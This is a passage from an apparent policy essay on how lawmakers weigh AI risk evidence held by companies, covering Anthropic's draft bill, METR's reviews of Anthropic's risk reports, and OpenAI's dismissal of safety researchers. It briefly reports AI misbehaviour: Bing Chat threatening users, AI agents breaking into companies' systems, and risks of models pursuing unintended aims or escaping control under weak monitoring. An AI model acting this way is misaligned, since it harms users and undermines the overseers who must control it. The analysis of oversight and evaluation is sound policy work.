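A cause can become tied to a company or funder in much the same way. Critics can now respond to anything Anthropic supports by saying that it serves the company's interests, as Sacks did when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. A legislator can say the same without reading the proposal.

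A bill identified with one party can still pass. Colorado's insurance law passed without Republican votes because Democrats had enough votes alone. Advocates who want support from both parties can recruit messengers from each, as the coalition against the moratorium did, or start with mild measures such as requiring companies to tell people when they use AI. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats vote for a notice requirement as a first step and Republicans vote for it to prevent anything stricter. The Illinois votes are consistent with that concern, though two votes in one state are weak evidence.

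### When the companies hold the evidence

The people who know the most about AI systems are usually those who build and sell them, and they can choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers couldn't learn much from it.

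A more serious case came to light in August 2026. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this. But a lawmaker who had asked about the filters in 2025 would have had to rely on the company's answer, and the company itself may not have known about the gap.

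Even honest researchers produce more evidence on some dangers than on others. A laboratory can easily test whether a model will insult an ethnic group, but not how the model will affect society over ten years. A long run without accidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded. Companies also have legal reasons not to investigate dangers closely. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible danger could later help someone sue the company.

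They worry most about calls for more proof, which tobacco and fossil fuel companies used for decades to delay regulation. To make the point, they print three short passages and ask readers to guess the source of each. One comes from 1965 testimony on tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

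The striking resemblance is weak evidence about the letter, because someone who honestly thinks the evidence is thin will use much the same words as someone who is paid to say so. There would be more reason for suspicion if a person calling for more proof stood to gain from the delay. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't list. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or software companies. The five included Fei-Fei Li, who also helped lead Newsom's working group. The article now says that several of its authors have unlisted affiliations, but it doesn't name them.

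### How much does it help to disclose funding?

Requiring experts to disclose who pays them costs little and is hard to object to, but it may do less good than people expect. In the cheap-talk example, the safety group's expert wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the lawmaker does. If the lawmaker doesn't know about the bias and accepts whatever number the expert recommends, the rule will be 0.1 too strict almost every time, and the average squared error will be about 0.009. Once the lawmaker learns of the bias, the expert can no longer credibly give an exact number, only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the average squared error rises to 0.031.

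After disclosure, though, the mistakes no longer all favour the safety group. Disclosure also reduces the error when the hidden bias is large. With a bias of 0.5, the average squared error is 0.167 if the lawmaker is fooled and 0.083 if the lawmaker ignores the expert. Disclosure looks most useful for showing a lawmaker which way an expert leans, so that the lawmaker can also ask one who leans the other way. In the example with a bias of 0.1, asking both cut the error to less than 0.001.

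There is little direct evidence of how officials react to disclosure. Aides already judge think tanks by ideology, so they might pay more attention to a funder's name than the public paid to the author labels in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

### Should lawmakers wait for better evidence?

There is a good-faith case for waiting to regulate. Dickinson argues that people have often greeted new technologies with wonder, then fear, then laws, citing examples such as printing, comic books and video games. Laws written at the fearful stage can lock in early designs and protect large companies, which can afford to comply. Changing a rule also takes so many procedures that agencies may leave an outdated one in place.

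Others make narrower versions of the argument. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to check them against. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants to know how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems before anyone writes new rules. The 2024 article on evidence-based policy required strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

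Casper and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing limits on what developers may build or release. But they think it makes rules about how developers work more urgent, because rules such as duties to register large models, assess risks and report incidents produce the missing evidence. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 such measures they list, and the United States one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

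The same uncertainty can count against a strict rule and in favour of a reporting rule. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real and, if it is, that it will do $40 billion of harm a year. A strict rule would prevent all the harm but cost $10 billion a year. Without more information, the lawmaker should wait, because the expected harm is only $8 billion a year. Now suppose a reporting rule would cost companies $1 billion once and reveal within a year whether the danger was real. The lawmaker could then pass the strict rule only if it was needed, at an expected cost of $2 billion a year. From the second year on, the reports would save an expected $6 billion a year.

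If nobody has to report anything, the lawmaker may know no more after waiting a year. The example also leaves out harm that can't be undone, which would strengthen the case for acting sooner.

But the example assumes that the reports reveal the truth, and real reports may not. SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that a serious breach might never appear in a report. Casper and colleagues are also too quick to call the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible". It may be negligible for Google, but a registration rule with a low threshold could burden a much smaller company.

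Critics also fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers. That is mostly right, although one alarming incident can lead people to conclude more than the evidence supports.

Some of the evidence that people were waiting for in 2024 now exists. AI agents have broken into the systems of real companies, so loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. We can't tell from those break-ins how likely a catastrophe is.

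### A company's private draft

A company with good contacts and unmatched knowledge of its own models can ask for rules that suit it, and lawmakers will struggle to tell which parts benefit the public. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to people in Congress.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as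 long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and might make it even harder legally to stop a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no law, because it would override so much state law.

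Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had been openly advocating since June. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but pointed to safety measures that had cost it money, including strict biological safeguards and its support for SB 53. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of that law than the one that passed.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than statements. Such actions by Anthropic show that it sometimes gives up profit for safety, but not that it was doing so in this bill. The gap in the filters makes the biological safeguards a weaker example, although it affected contractors' chats rather than the public's.

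Publicity was a fairly effective remedy. Within four days of Politico's story, Anthropic had promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. The criticism may have influenced that proposal, though he could have been planning it already. But outside experts could point out the draft's flaws only after someone leaked it. Lawmakers could get such criticism without a leak by publishing the drafts that lobbyists give them.

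### Safety groups that need the companies

Safety groups deserve the same suspicion. Public First has taken at least $20 million from Anthropic, so it may hesitate to criticise its donor. Some people who benefit from the money do speak out. Alex Bores, whom Public First had backed for Congress, was among the critics of Anthropic's draft. But he had already lost his primary by then, so he risked less than a candidate who was still campaigning would have.

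Dependence on a company for information may be harder to escape than dependence on its money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can judge a company's safety claims properly only if the company gives it access. Two of its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the terms of that access can vary.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend | Risks from AI doing AI research |
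| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, but models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions in October and that METR changed none of its conclusions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to be more dangerous, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought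 that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is a good argument for access to company records, since the public report alone would have reassured readers too much. It is also good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. But a right to veto can influence a review even if it is never used, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its wording before the company sees it. Nobody outside METR can rule that out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had better protection in November, since readers could at least learn that something was missing and whether it mattered to the conclusions.

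Outside review can also change what a company tells the public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't support its own conclusion. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no powers that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair, but few people can evaluate frontier models, and most of them probably know someone at a leading developer, so a strict rule on independence could exclude everyone qualified to do the work.

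### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs a company's employees to feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

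The researchers give a different account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the breach of Hugging Face, and Korbak says he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

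Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control who shares what with outsiders, even those it has invited, and a researcher could break such a rule while trying to make AI safer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted early that month that OpenAI hadn't said what information the researchers shared, so the public can't judge how far each account is true.

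Regardless of who is right, an engineer who sees three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved an evaluator will probably be more careful about what to tell the next evaluator. The researchers said they feared that the way people had talked about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement at the company.

### What guaranteed access would take

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But Anthropic could withdraw its promise, whereas bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't make them leave.

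A law could give evaluators rights that a company can't withdraw. It would have to specify which records they may see, let them publish their conclusions, and protect employees who answer their questions. It should also stop a developer from choosing its own evaluator. Anthropic's draft would have banned fees that depended on the results, but a developer that can choose its evaluator can still switch to a more lenient one the next year. A public body could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, so its effect is unknown.

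Full access wouldn't settle every question. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of audits because there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Without a standard like those accountants use to check a company's books, AI evaluators mostly have to use judgement. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that many people can debate it. This would help outsiders with no contacts, but some evidence, such as a test of how well a model helps to design a pathogen, is too dangerous to publish.

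Government needs people who can understand that kind of evidence, which is one reason to hire more technical staff. Congress has been short of them since it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Zelizer's experiment with briefings is the best evidence that in-house staff can change what legislators do. Furnas found that aides generally trust Congress's own nonpartisan bodies more than any think tank. Neither result comes from a subject as technical as AI.

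Hiring technical staff has its own problems. Many would come from AI companies and expect to go back. Support for hiring them is also partisan. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own AI expertise.

The counsel working on the incident-reporting bill would still be better off with an in-house engineer. If the developer had to hand over the logs, the engineer would probably need only a few days to check its claim about thousands of harmless test failures.
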